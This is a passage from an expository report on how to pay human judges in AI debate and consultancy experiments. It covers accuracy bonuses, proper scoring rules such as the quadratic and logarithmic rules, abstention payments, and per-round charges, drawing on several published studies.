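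In the two tasks where the bonus worked, people who spent longer did better. Each extra minute of proofreading was associated with 0.42 more mistakes found. In the two transcription tasks, time and quality had no significant relationship. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend a small pilot at fixed pay to see whether slower workers do better. The same check would have predicted Enke and colleagues' results, because students who took longer at a given level of pay scored hardly any better.

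The check is less reliable for debates. Slower judges might be more accurate because they are more conscientious, in which case paying a careless judge to slow down might achieve little. Reading time could also look useless even though it helps, if judges spend longer on the hardest debates and often get them wrong.

### Whether small payments crowd out interest

Some psychologists argue that paying for performance weakens a person's own interest in a task, an effect known as crowding out. If they are right, an accuracy bonus could make judges less careful.

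The best-known evidence is from Gneezy and Rustichini (1998), in *Pay Enough*, who gave 160 students at the University of Haifa 45 minutes to answer 50 questions from a university admissions test. Every student received 60 shekels for attending. The researchers divided them into four groups of 40 and paid each group a different amount per correct answer:

| Payment per correct answer | Average correct answers out of 50 | Students with fewer than 16 correct |
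|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 6 |
| 0.1 shekel | 23.1 | 11 |
| 1 shekel | 34.7 | 0 |
| 3 shekels | 34.1 | 0 |

The smallest payment seems to have been worse than none, hence the title of the published version, *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000). At that rate, a student with a perfect score would have earned 5 shekels, or 8% of the attendance fee. Liu and colleagues' bonus of 11% of base pay is uncomfortably close to this.

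The harm is less certain than the title suggests. A difference as large as the one between no payment and the smallest payment would arise by chance about 9% of the time. Much of the difference came from students who barely tried. Without those who got fewer than 16 answers right, the averages were 33.1 with no payment and 30.7 with the smallest payment, and the gap was no longer significant. But the tiny payment may be what made those students give up, so excluding them could hide a real effect.

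Gneezy and Rustichini saw a similar pattern when pairs of teenagers collected donations for charity. Thirty pairs who received no payment collected an average of 239 shekels. Pairs who kept 1% collected 154, and pairs who kept 10% collected 219. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that mentioning money makes people see what had been a favour or an enjoyable challenge as a badly paid job.

DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *What Motivates Effort?*, ran a much larger test and found no crowding out. They paid 9,861 Mechanical Turk workers a flat $1 to press two keys alternately for ten minutes, and gave each of 18 groups a different incentive. A payment of one cent per hundred points raised performance by 33% compared with no payment, and ten cents raised it by another 7%. Even a tenth of a cent, which came to roughly 2 cents over the session, raised it by 24%. The 208 academic experts who forecast the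 results expected this payment to reduce effort by 12% on average.

The larger study's result may not apply to debate judging, because pressing two keys is so dull that workers had little interest to lose. Debate judging is more like the Haifa test, since many people enjoy puzzles. Even so, crowding out is no reason to avoid a substantial bonus, because Haifa students who earned one or three shekels per answer did better than those who earned nothing. Mao, Kamar and colleagues also found, in *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, that paid workers with suitable incentives could match the accuracy of volunteers. A token bonus is a doubtful choice because it pays a judge almost nothing for reading and might make the work feel badly paid.

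Cutting or withdrawing a bonus may reduce effort. Gneezy and Rustichini describe an experiment by the psychologist Edward Deci in which students who had been paid to solve a puzzle later spent less of their free time on it than unpaid students did. Yin and colleagues found that workers whose bonus fell from 32 cents to 4 between two picture tasks did worse on the second. Workers had five differences to find in each task, and the change in this group's average score was 0.62 differences worse than the change among workers offered 4 cents both times. Judges who work for several weeks might react the same way if the main experiment paid a smaller bonus than the pilot.

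### Which judging mistakes a bonus could prevent

None of these experiments used debate judges, but they suggest which parts of judging would respond to money. Some of the work resembles proofreading, such as checking whether a quotation supports its claim or noticing that a debater has ignored an objection. The judge of "The Cool War" who complained that A's evidence never mentioned arms had missed the words, and would have found them on a second reading. A bonus is most likely to prevent errors of this kind.

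Other parts of judging are more like the puzzles in Nairobi. To settle the same debate, the judge had to see why it mattered that Pashkov's conversation with the Cubans came before the arrests. More time gives a judge more chances to see this but doesn't guarantee it. Money may also do little to protect judges from persuasive style. Liu and colleagues built anchoring into their debates as one of the tricks, and a bonus worth a month's income did not eliminate anchoring in Nairobi.

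As with the heavily accented speech, more effort won't recover evidence that is missing from a finished transcript. A bonus could help more in interactive debates, where judges can ask for the missing evidence.

How much accuracy can improve also depends on who is judging, and the judges with the most room to improve need the smallest bonus. Among Khan and colleagues' vetted judges, inattention contributed to wrong verdicts in only about 3% of debates. If five more minutes of reading had prevented all of those errors, the bonus for a correct verdict would have to be $50 to repay a judge on a fixed fee of $18 an hour for the extra time. Hurried crowd judges might gain 20 percentage points of accuracy from the same five minutes, in which case a $7.50 bonus would be enough.

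Individual performance varies widely even when everyone earns the same. In a comparison of the Haifa results published in Decision Science News, median scores differed by at most 13 correct answers between pay levels. Within the one-shekel group, the gap between the bottom and top quarters of students was also 13, from 28 to 41. Selecting better judges could therefore matter as much as raising their pay.

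Practice can also substitute for money. From a few experiments, Camerer and Hogarth estimate that one session of experience improves performance about as much as tripling the incentive, or more. Those experiments mostly involved auctions and market games, where people learn a strategy. But a debate judge who has been fooled by a confident opening may learn something they wouldn't learn from a larger bonus. Overconfident judges would also learn from practice with feedback that they make mistakes, which they can't learn from a bonus alone.

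### Thresholds, penalties and tournaments

When each judge decides many debates, the experimenter can pay for a total score instead of for each verdict. Suppose a judge decides ten debates, and careful reading again takes five extra minutes per debate and raises accuracy from 70% to 80%. The extra time costs the judge $15 in all. Careful reading raises the chance of getting at least eight verdicts right from 38% to 68%, so a single bonus of about $51 for reaching eight repays the extra time on average.

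On average, this costs the experimenter about $3.50 per debate, compared with $12 for a separate $15 bonus on each verdict. It is cheaper because a careless judge is much less likely to win the bonus by luck. Requiring ten correct verdicts out of ten, with a prize of $190, would reduce the cost to about $2 per debate. But only 11% of careful judges would win the prize, and most people would probably stop trying. In Ho and colleagues' proofreading task, targets of 25% and 75% of the mistakes found by others seemed to improve the work, while a target of 100% had no significant effect.

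A threshold can also change judges' behaviour partway through. If the bonus requires eight correct answers out of ten, a judge gains nothing from further care after making three mistakes or getting eight right. Hiding the running score until the end avoids most of this problem.

Another way to save money is to choose one debate at random and pay a larger bonus on that one. Camerer and Hogarth judged this roughly equivalent to paying for every choice, at least in simple tasks. DellaVigna and Pope's workers, however, put in less effort for a chance of payment than for a guaranteed payment of the same average value. They also worked less hard when payment was delayed by two or four weeks, so a debate experimenter with an answer key has good reason to pay promptly.

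Penalties strengthen the incentive because effort depends on the gap between what a judge earns for a right answer and for a wrong one. An experimenter could drop base pay and offer $15 for a correct verdict and nothing for a wrong one. The gap is the same as with base pay plus a $15 bonus, but each careful verdict costs an average of $12 instead of $16.50. However, a careful judge would earn nothing one time in five. Cautious people might refuse the job, and Camerer and Hogarth note that university ethics committees strongly object to imposing losses on participants.

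A milder version credits the bonus in advance and takes it back after a poor result. Workers in DellaVigna and Pope's study responded somewhat more to this than to an ordinary bonus, but the difference was not significant. In one study in Camerer and Hogarth's review, participants who faced stiff penalties for inaccurate forecasts experimented more with their answers and did worse overall.

Tournaments, which pay only the best performers, encourage risk in a different way. For example, ten judges might be level before the final debate and competing for a $100 prize, which they will split if they tie. All of them think answer A is 70% likely to be correct. If all ten choose A, they tie whichever answer is correct and get $10 each. If one judge switches to B, that judge has a 30% chance of winning the whole prize, worth $30 on average, but is reporting an answer they believe is probably wrong.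 Camerer and Hogarth observe that researchers have not carefully tested whether people take such gambles.

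## Paying judges by stated confidence

An accuracy bonus gives judges no reason to state their confidence honestly. An experimenter who plans to use the stated confidences needs a payment formula under which judges earn the most by being honest.

The most obvious formula, paying judges in proportion to the probability they placed on the correct answer, rewards exaggeration. Suppose the experimenter pays one cent per percentage point. A judge who believes A is 70% likely to be correct, and reports 70%, gets 70 cents if A is correct and 30 cents if B is, an average of 58 cents. If the same judge reports 100% for A, they get $1 seven times out of ten and nothing otherwise, an average of 70 cents.

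A proper scoring rule avoids this problem. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) calls a rule proper if, whatever the judge believes, no report earns more on average than reporting that belief truthfully. The rule is strictly proper if every other report earns less on average.

### The quadratic and logarithmic rules

Let q be the probability that the judge states for answer A. The quadratic rule pays

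1 − (1 − q)² if A is correct, and 1 − q² if B is correct.

The logarithmic rule pays

ln q if A is correct, and ln(1 − q) if B is correct.

Now let p be the probability that the judge privately gives to A. Under the quadratic rule, the judge's expected payment is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)(1 − q²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

The judge can change only the last term, a deduction equal to the squared distance between the report and the belief. It is zero when q equals p, so the honest report earns the most. Under the logarithmic rule, the expected payment is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above it, so the expected payment also peaks at the honest report.

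The two rules differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. A judge who gives 90% to the wrong answer scores 0.19 under the quadratic rule, and one who gives it 99% scores 0.02. Under the logarithmic rule, the same judges score −2.3 and −4.6, and a judge who gives the wrong answer 100% scores minus infinity. Michael and colleagues used a logarithmic score, with a turn penalty, for their leaderboard. Decision Science News lists a third popular rule, the spherical, which pays q/√(q² + (1 − q)²), where q is the probability placed on the correct answer.

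### Turning a score into dollars

The quadratic rule is easy to convert into money. On a $1 scale, it pays between $0 and $1, and a judge who reports 50% gets 75 cents whichever answer is correct.

The logarithmic rule sometimes produces a fine, which an experimenter can't easily collect from a crowd judge. If the payment in dollars is a base-2 logarithm plus 1, a report of 50% earns nothing and a certain, correct report earns $1. If the software also limits reports to between 5% and 95%, as Khan and colleagues' software did, the largest possible loss is $3.32. The experimenter can avoid fines by adding $3.32 to every payment. This doesn't change which report is best, but a judge who reads nothing and reports 50% then collects $3.32.

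Replacing each loss with zero would be cheaper, but it would remove the incentive to report confidence honestly. A judge who is 70% sure and loses no money for a mistake earns an average of 34 cents by reporting 70%, but 65 cents by reporting the maximum of 95%.

### Four cents for exaggerating, eight cents for reading

A proper rule pays judges the most on average when they report their true confidence, but the advantage may be small. Suppose a judge believes that A is 70% likely to be correct, and the experimenter uses the quadratic rule with a $1 scale. An honest report pays 91 cents if A is correct and 51 cents if it isn't, for an average of 79 cents. A report of 90% pays 99 cents or 19 cents, for an average of 75 cents, so overstating confidence by 20 points costs the judge 4 cents on average.

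The reward for effort is also small. A judge who honestly reports 60% confidence earns an average of 76 cents, and one who reads more carefully and honestly reports 80% earns an average of 84 cents, or 8 cents more. Under a plain $1 accuracy bonus, raising accuracy from 60% to 80% earns the judge an average of 20 cents more.

The difference comes from how much the quadratic rule pays judges who don't know the answer. An honest judge with confidence p earns 1 − p(1 − p) dollars on average, which is 75 cents at 50% and $1 at 100%. Only the last 25 cents depend on knowing anything, and judges earn most of that by going from fairly sure to certain. Going from 50% to 60% adds 1 cent, while going from 90% to 100% adds 9.

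Judges are usually more confident in some verdicts than in others. If careful reading made a judge certain in half the debates and 60% confident in the rest, accuracy would again be 80%, but the quadratic rule would pay an average of 88 cents. The gain from reading would be 12 cents instead of 8, because the judge can report which verdicts are certain. The accuracy bonus would still pay 20 cents for the same improvement.

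These small sums matter when a judge's reading time is worth money. In the earlier example, five more minutes of reading takes $1.50 worth of the judge's time and raises accuracy from 70% to 80%. The quadratic rule pays an average of 5 cents more per dollar of its scale for that improvement, so the scale must be at least $30 to make the reading worthwhile. At that scale, a careful judge would earn an average of $25.20 per debate, compared with $12 under the $15 accuracy bonus that gives the same incentive.

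An experimenter could avoid paying for a report of 50% by subtracting 75 cents from every payment and multiplying the rest by four. A certain, correct report would still earn $1. Going from 60% to 80% confidence would earn a judge 32 cents more on average, a larger gain than under the accuracy bonus. But a certain, wrong report would cost the judge $3. The quadratic rule is a weak incentive for effort mainly because the experimenter can't charge judges for their mistakes.

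### Scoring rules designed for effort

Li and colleagues looked for the proper rule that gives people the most to gain from effort when every payment must be between $0 and $1. In their model, a person starts with a known belief and chooses whether to make an effort. Effort brings information, which moves the belief up or down. The best rule has the largest gap between expected pay with and without the information.

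For a judge who starts at 50%, an optimal payment rule is V-shaped. Expected pay is lowest at 50% and rises in a straight line towards certainty on either side. With two answers, this rule is the plain accuracy bonus, which pays $1 for favouring the correct answer and nothing for favouring the wrong one. The table compares it with the quadratic rule for this judge.

| Confidence in the favoured answer after reading | Gain from reading, $1 accuracy bonus | Gain from reading, quadratic rule with a $1 scale |
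|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 cents | 1 cent |
| 80% | 30 cents | 9 cents |
| 100% | 50 cents | 25 cents |

In dollars, each gain under the quadratic rule is the square of the gain under the accuracy bonus. Li and colleagues proved that this is the worst case in general. When the best rule offers a gain of c, the quadratic rule may offer only c². The shortfall is therefore proportionally greatest when the judge learns little from reading, as in a hard debate.

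The accuracy bonus is only weakly proper, since a judge who favours A earns the same for stating 51% or 99%. Li and colleagues point out that mixing in a small amount of a strictly proper rule fixes this while barely reducing the incentive for effort. For example, an experimenter could pay 90 cents for the correct answer and up to 10 cents by the quadratic rule. Raising accuracy from 60% to 80% would then earn a judge an extra 18.8 cents on average. However, reporting 90% with a belief of 70% would cost the judge only 0.4 cents on average, so the experimenter would still rely on judges to care about a fraction of a cent or to report honestly regardless of pay.

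The best payment rule changes when the judge already favors one answer. Suppose the opening statements leave a judge at 70% for A, and reading the rebuttals will move them to either 90% or 50%, with equal chances. The judge can do equally well by picking A in both cases, so a plain accuracy bonus pays nothing extra for reading the rebuttals. Under the rule given by Li and colleagues' formula, the judge picks one answer and, if it is correct, receives 43 cents for A or $1 for B. At 70%, either choice pays 30 cents on average. After reading the rebuttals, the judge picks A at 90% or B at 50%, which raises the average to 44 cents. Reading therefore adds 14 cents to expected pay, compared with 4 cents under the quadratic rule.

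To set such odds, the experimenter needs to know the judge's belief after the openings. If asked, a judge who intends to back A could pretend to lean towards B to get better odds. Li and colleagues suggest estimating the starting belief from samples, and the average opinion of other judges who read the same openings might serve. If the experimenter has no estimate, the quadratic rule is a defensible choice. Li and colleagues proved that its worst case is within a factor of 32 of the best that any single rule can guarantee, though this bound is loose.

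When a judge decides several debates, the experimenter can also strengthen the incentive to read carefully by letting the judge choose which verdict determines the pay. Suppose there are ten debates, and careful reading has a 10% chance of revealing the answer to each one and otherwise leaves the judge with a 50% chance of being right. If the experimenter spreads $1 evenly over the ten verdicts, reading all the debates earns the judge an extra 5 cents on average. If the whole dollar instead depends on one verdict that the judge picks after reading, the average gain is 33 cents. Li and colleagues proposed this kind of scheme for students who grade each other's work. Its weakness is that a judge who finds one easy debate early has no reason to read the others.

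In *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort*, Hartline, Shan and colleagues (2022) consider people who choose how much effort to put into each task. They found that one of two simple schemes always comes within a constant factor of the best scheme. The first adds up the scores on separate tasks and keeps the total between a minimum and a maximum. The second pays the maximum if the reports pass a threshold and nothing otherwise, like a single bonus for getting eight out of ten verdicts right.

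These results are mathematical and don't come from experiments with judges. They assume that people know how much they will learn from reading, understand the payment scheme and care only about their average payment. Experiments in which people state probabilities cast doubt on the last two assumptions.

### People who misreport when they see the incentives

A cautious judge has a reason to shade reports towards 50% under the quadratic rule, because reporting 50% guarantees 75 cents. Economists have tried to remove this reason by offering a chance to win a fixed prize, with the quadratic score as the probability of winning. Since the judge either wins the prize or doesn't, the only way to do better is to raise the chance of winning, and an honest report gives the highest chance. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) credits this lottery-based rule to a 1961 paper by Smith. Hossain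 and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, showed that honesty is optimal under it whatever a person's attitude to risk, and their work made the rule popular.

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people are honest under this rule. They told students in Pittsburgh the chance, such as 80%, that a computer had selected a red urn instead of a blue one, and then asked them to report that chance. An honest participant only had to repeat the number. The prize was $8. The last column of this table, calculated from the rule, gives the overall chance of winning when the chance of red is 80%.

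| Stated chance of red | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Danz and colleagues told every group that accurate reports gave the best chance of winning. In one group, which also saw the chances of winning for each report they considered, 41.5% of reports were false, compared with 21.7% in a group that didn't see them. When the correct report was not 50%, the false-report rates were 52.8% in the informed group and 20.3% in the other. Most of the informed group's false reports erred towards 50%.

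The students' comments suggest why. Several had noticed that a report of 50% gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn the computer had picked, and they liked the safety. Lowering a report from 80% to 70% raises the chance of winning on blue by 15 points and reduces it on red by only 5. Because red is four times as likely, the change reduces the overall chance of winning, but only by one point, worth 8 cents.

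In another group, Danz and colleagues added a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning. False reports fell to 32.5%, a drop that could be due to chance, and no longer leaned towards 50%. A further group began without the numbers but saw its chances of winning after each round. Its false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. People learned to misreport from the feedback, and debate judges who see a score after every verdict could do the same. Khan and colleagues' judges misunderstood their practice score and erred in the opposite direction, claiming too much confidence.

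Repeating a given number is much easier than judging a debate, but Danz and colleagues also ran a task closer to weighing evidence, in which participants saw balls drawn from the selected urn and gave updated probabilities. When the correct probability was well away from both 50% and certainty, participants who saw the incentives answered exactly 50% in 11.6% of cases, compared with 2.9% for those who didn't. The quadratic rule in its ordinary cash form did no better in an online version of the test, where 39.2% of reports were false when people saw the incentives and 25.6% when they didn't.

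Such reports can hide a real difference between groups. Danz and colleagues repeated a study of men's and women's confidence in winning an arithmetic contest. When participants weren't shown the payment numbers, women rated their chance of winning about 15 percentage points lower than equally skilled men did. The gap fell to 4 points, and was no longer significant, when participants saw the numbers. An experiment comparing judges' confidence in debate and consultancy could miss a real difference in the same way.

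The finding seems sound within this setting. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalysed the original data and confirmed the pull towards 50%. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) conclude in a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful reports.

### Paying crowd workers for their probabilities

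Crowd workers might need incentives more than laboratory students. Burdea and Woon (2021), in *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, randomly assigned 470 Mechanical Turk workers to a flat fee, the lottery-based rule or another lottery method. They described the lottery-based rule without a formula. The computer draws two random numbers, and the worker wins if the statement is true and their reported probability equals or exceeds at least one of them. They also told workers that accurate reports gave the best chance of the bonus.

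Average accuracy was the same under all three methods on questions about dice and similar events, where Burdea and Woon knew the correct probabilities. Less educated workers did better with the lotteries. Workers rated the lottery-based rule harder to understand than the flat fee (2.96 versus 2.43 on a five-point scale) and said it took more effort.

The workers also stated how sure they were of their answers to a factual quiz. Here the flat fee produced the most reports of exactly 50%, and the lottery-based rule produced the fewest. Danz and colleagues found the reverse, probably because their participants had a different reason for choosing 50%. Those students already knew the probability and chose 50% for safety, whereas a crowd worker on a flat fee may choose it to avoid thinking. Burdea and Woon conclude that a payment rule is more useful for hard questions, where it encourages people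 to form an opinion. Judging a debate also requires forming an opinion on a hard question.

*A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026), a newer study, is less favourable to the lottery-based rule. It found that the rule took more time and effort than asking people for a probability without paying for accuracy, and led to larger errors. Skill at reasoning about probability did not protect people from these errors. The study covers only probabilities that people could work out from the information given, so it doesn't rule out a benefit on hard questions.

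For a debate experiment, the evidence supports telling judges that reporting their confidence honestly earns the most, without showing them the payment numbers. In Danz and colleagues' study, a short verbal description of the rule did little harm, with 24.5% of reports false. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* adds that an experimenter can truthfully say honesty earns the most only if a rule with that property exists, so the payments still have to follow one. Danz and colleagues were uneasy about this solution because incentives that work best when nobody sees them are hardly working as incentives. They suggest asking for less precise reports and making the differences in pay between them larger, for example by asking only which answer is likelier or whether confidence exceeds some cutoff.

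### Paying a judge not to answer

Abstention is a question about a cutoff. Suppose a correct answer earns R, a wrong answer costs L and an abstention earns A. A judge with confidence p should answer when

pR − (1 − p)L > A, which means p > (A + L) / (R + L).

The experimenter sets the confidence at which answering becomes worthwhile by choosing the three amounts. In a debate with two answers, this cutoff has to be above 50%, or no judge will ever have a reason to abstain.

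*Double or Nothing* (2014) proposes a payment scheme that encourages crowd workers to answer a question only when their confidence exceeds a chosen cutoff, and to skip it otherwise. The experimenter hides a few questions with known answers in the task. Each correct answer to one of these multiplies the worker's reward, a skipped question leaves it unchanged, and a wrong answer reduces it to zero. The multiplier is 1 divided by the cutoff, so it is 2 for a cutoff of 50% and about 1.33 for a cutoff of 75%. The paper proves that this is the only scheme that both creates the intended incentive and satisfies a condition against paying workers whose answers are all wrong.

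The scheme avoids negative payments but makes each mistake very expensive. A judge who is right 90% of the time and answers three hidden questions has a 27% chance of losing the whole reward. With ten hidden questions, the chance is 65%.

An abstention payment also rewards judges who don't read. With two answers, a judge who skips the debate can still collect A, so the reward for effort is only what a well-informed answer earns above A. A generous abstention payment reduces wrong verdicts from unsure judges, but it also gives all judges less reason to resolve their doubts.

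### A debate study that changed its payments

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, paid debate judges under two such schemes. They used QuALITY questions that already had a written argument for each of two answers, and hired professional writers to add a counter-argument to each argument. The judges could also look at the story for a limited time, whereas most debate experiments hide it.

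The team advertised for judges on Upwork, a freelancing platform, and received 144 applications. Applicants wrote a short paragraph on whether logic or evidence helps more in assessing an argument, and another telling a persuasive story about their favourite fruit. The researchers rated 56 applicants as strong and hired the 32 with the most relevant experience, preferring teachers, writers and lawyers to programmers and doctors. After a pilot, they kept the 16 who had performed best when they could see the story being debated.

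The researchers also used the pilot to set the time limit. These 16 judges took a median of 73 seconds over the first arguments and 117 seconds over the judgment with the story. The 75th percentiles were 101 and 195 seconds. These add up to 296 seconds, so the researchers set a limit of five minutes for each judgment in the main study.

Judges answered by moving a slider with seven positions. The middle position meant abstention, and the three on each side meant slight, moderate or complete confidence in that answer. The bonus depended on the position and on which answer was correct:

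| Slider position | Original bonus | Revised bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Completely confident, correct | +$0.60 | +$0.45 |
| Moderately confident, correct | +$0.45 | +$0.40 |
| Slightly confident, correct | +$0.30 | +$0.35 |
| Abstain | +$0.15 | +$0.20 |
| Slightly confident, wrong | −$0.05 | −$0.17 |
| Moderately confident, wrong | −$0.30 | −$0.33 |
| Completely confident, wrong | −$0.60 | −$0.55 |

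The negative amounts came out of what a judge had earned on other questions, and no judge finished below zero.

The cutoff for answering is the probability of being right at which slight confidence, the lowest-risk way to answer, earns the same on average as abstaining. It is (0.15 + 0.05) / (0.30 + 0.05), or about 57%, under the original bonuses and (0.20 + 0.17) / (0.35 + 0.17), or about 71%, under the revised ones. Parrish and colleagues give the cutoffs as 60% and 75% because they calculated them in steps of five percentage points.

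The same arithmetic shows that the names of the slider positions did not match the levels of confidence at which they paid best. Under the original bonuses, complete confidence paid best for anyone more than 67% sure. A judge who was 90% sure earned an average of 26.5 cents by choosing slight confidence, compared with 48 cents for complete confidence. Under the revised bonuses, complete confidence paid best for judges who were at least about 81% sure.

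Parrish and colleagues changed the bonuses because judges were stating more confidence than expected. Some of that confidence may have been a sensible response to the payments. The judges were right on nearly four-fifths of the questions they answered, and the original scheme paid most for complete confidence when a judge was that likely to be right. But in a survey, several judges gave other reasons, saying they avoided abstaining because they disliked appearing indecisive or thought the task was to pick whichever answer sounded more correct.

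### More abstentions, little change in accuracy

In the main study, judges saw either the arguments with quotations from the story or the quotations alone. They made a first judgment, then a second after seeing the counter-arguments or additional quotations. The last column of the table excludes abstentions.

| Material and judgment | Bonus | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy of answers given |
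|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments, first | Original | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% | 78% |
| Arguments, first | Revised | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% | 82% |
| Arguments, second | Original | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| Arguments, second | Revised | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |
| Quotations only, first | Original | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 81% |
| Quotations only, first | Revised | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 82% |
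| Quotations only, second | Original | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| Quotations only, second | Revised | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |

Judges abstained much more often under the revised bonuses. With arguments shown, abstentions at the first judgment rose from 6.8% to 26.1%, and accuracy on the questions they answered rose from about 78% to 82%. Parrish and colleagues found no significant effect of the bonuses on accuracy once they left out abstentions. They also found no significant effect of the arguments or the second round.

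Stated confidence did differ significantly between the two schemes in an analysis using all seven slider positions, with F(1,12) = 13.2. An F statistic compares the size of an effect with the variation that chance would produce, and a value this high would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

The extra abstentions left about 12 fewer correct answers and 7 fewer wrong ones per 100 first judgments with arguments. When the experimenter can't use an abstention, this trade is worthwhile only if a wrong verdict does more than 1.7 times as much harm as a correct one does good. The trade is more attractive if abstentions go to a second judge, since the answers lost to abstention were only about 63% accurate.

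The revised bonuses also weakened the reward for effort. Under the original scheme, a judge whose confidence and accuracy rose from 60% to 80% earned an extra 20 cents on average, as much as under a $1 accuracy bonus. Under the revised scheme, the same judge would abstain at 60% and collect 20 cents, or answer at 80% and average about 25 cents, so reading more carefully earned only about 5 cents more. If the judges noticed this, some of them may have abstained on debates they could have worked out. The results can't show whether this happened, because abstentions after careful thought are recorded the same way as abstentions to save time.

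### What changed along with the bonuses

Parrish and colleagues had the same judges work under the original bonuses and later under the revised ones, rather than assigning judges to a scheme at random, so the judges had more practice by the time the revised scheme began. In the main study, they learned their bonus after each question, and between rounds they learned their overall accuracy. This feedback alone could have made them more cautious.

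The instructions changed at the same time. The researchers told judges that deciding when to abstain was a key part of the task and that abstaining was far better than answering wrongly. They also promised not to disqualify anyone for abstaining often. This promise may have mattered more than a few cents, because half of the original judges had already lost their place after the pilot. Under the original scheme, a judge who feared being dropped next had a good reason to keep answering, whatever the bonus for abstaining. No group received only the new instructions or only the new bonuses, so the study can't separate their effects.

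The 12 in F(1,12) implies that only 13 judges contributed to the accuracy comparison. The change in their slider use was large enough to detect in so small a group, but a four-percentage-point improvement in accuracy could easily go undetected. The study therefore leaves open whether the revised bonuses made the judges' answers more reliable.

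## Time limits and charges for extra rounds

Experimenters have to decide how long a judge may take to reach a verdict. With unlimited rounds, the debaters could end up quoting the whole story, and the judge would no longer need their arguments. An experimenter can set a limit in minutes, fix the number of rounds in advance, or let the judge continue and charge for each extra round.

A time limit mostly affects slow and careful judges, since someone who skims for 30 seconds never reaches it. A fixed number of rounds lets judges reread without time pressure, but easy questions get as many speeches as hard ones. Charging for extra rounds lets judges use them on the questions where they help most, if judges can tell which questions those are.

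### A charge of 0.05 points per round

Michael and colleagues used a charge. They scored each judge by the formula

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Reporting 50% immediately scores −1, and being certain of the correct answer immediately scores 0. The charge is the same whatever probability the judge reports, so honesty still earns the best average score.

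The score counted towards the leaderboard but not towards pay, and the researchers asked judges to maximise their average score. During each debate, a bar chart showed judges the score they would receive if each answer was correct. Debaters had leaderboards too, but they had no penalty for length because Michael and colleagues worried that a penalty would lead debaters who expected to lose to argue badly just to lose sooner.

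The two debaters could quote at most 500 characters per round between them, or about 1.8% of an average story, so quoting a whole story would take about 55 rounds. Going from 50% to certainty gains only one point, which equals the penalty for 20 rounds, so a judge who cared about the score would stop long before the debaters had quoted the whole story.

Michael and colleagues chose the charge by working out when another round would be worthwhile. An honest judge who is 90% sure expects a score, before charges, of

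0.9 log₂(0.9) + 0.1 log₂(0.1) ≈ −0.47.

At 92%, the expected score is −0.40. Two more percentage points of confidence therefore add about 0.07, more than the 0.05 charge. The researchers expected judges to continue until they were either very confident in their answer or fairly sure that more debate would be useless.

The same calculation gives the improvement needed at other levels of confidence:

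| Confidence now | Confidence that repays one more round |
|---|---|
| 50% | 63% |
| 70% | 74% |
| 90% | 91.5% |
| 99% | 99.7% |

These figures assume that a round slightly raises a judge's confidence, but the next speech can also lower it. Suppose a judge is 90% sure of A and sees a five-in-six chance that the next round will raise this to 98%, and a one-in-six chance that a good rebuttal will lower it to 50%. The judge's average confidence is still 90%, but the expected score rises from −0.47 to −0.28. The round is worth more than three times its price because it might reveal a mistake.

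The charge per round is also much smaller than the penalty for a confident mistake. A judge who gives 99% to the wrong answer scores −6.6, which is as much as the charge for 133 rounds.

### Scores worse than a coin flip

The experiment produced 413 judgments, with either people or GPT-4 as the debaters and consultants.

| Format | Judgments | Accuracy | Average rounds | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
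| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

The difference in accuracy between the two human formats was significant (p = 0.04). Neither AI format differed significantly from either human one.

In every format except human debate, the average judge would have scored better by reporting 50% at the start, which scores −1. Michael and colleagues attribute this to the charge for extra rounds. The charge for four rounds is 0.20 points, which is roughly how far the average scores in these formats fall below −1.

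But judges who are right about three-quarters of the time should score well above −1 before any charge. A judge with 80% accuracy who always reports 80% confidence averages −0.72. If the same judge always reports 97%, the average drops to −1.05. Overconfidence therefore probably lowered these judges' scores more than the charges for extra rounds did. In all four formats, judges who reported at least 90% confidence were right less often than they claimed.

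Overconfidence also weakens the evidence that the extra rounds were useless. Michael and colleagues measured how much judges learned by comparing their first and last probabilities for the correct answer on the same logarithmic scale. Judges gained 0.09 points per round in human debates and between 0.00 and 0.01 in the other formats. Yet judges in those other formats began near 50% and ended up right at least 74% of the time, so they must have learned something. The average gain can hide this learning because one mistake at 97% confidence cancels the gains from about four correct verdicts at the same confidence.

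### Stopping too early and staying too long

In human debates, 25% of wrong verdicts came after a single round, before either debater had answered the other. In another 8%, the judge switched sides and ended the debate before the debater they had turned against could reply. The 38% of wrong verdicts that involved missed arguments could overlap with either group.

These percentages represent only about six, two and nine debates, and the researchers looked for these problems only in wrong verdicts. If a quarter of the correct verdicts also came after one round, there would be no sign that stopping early caused the mistakes.

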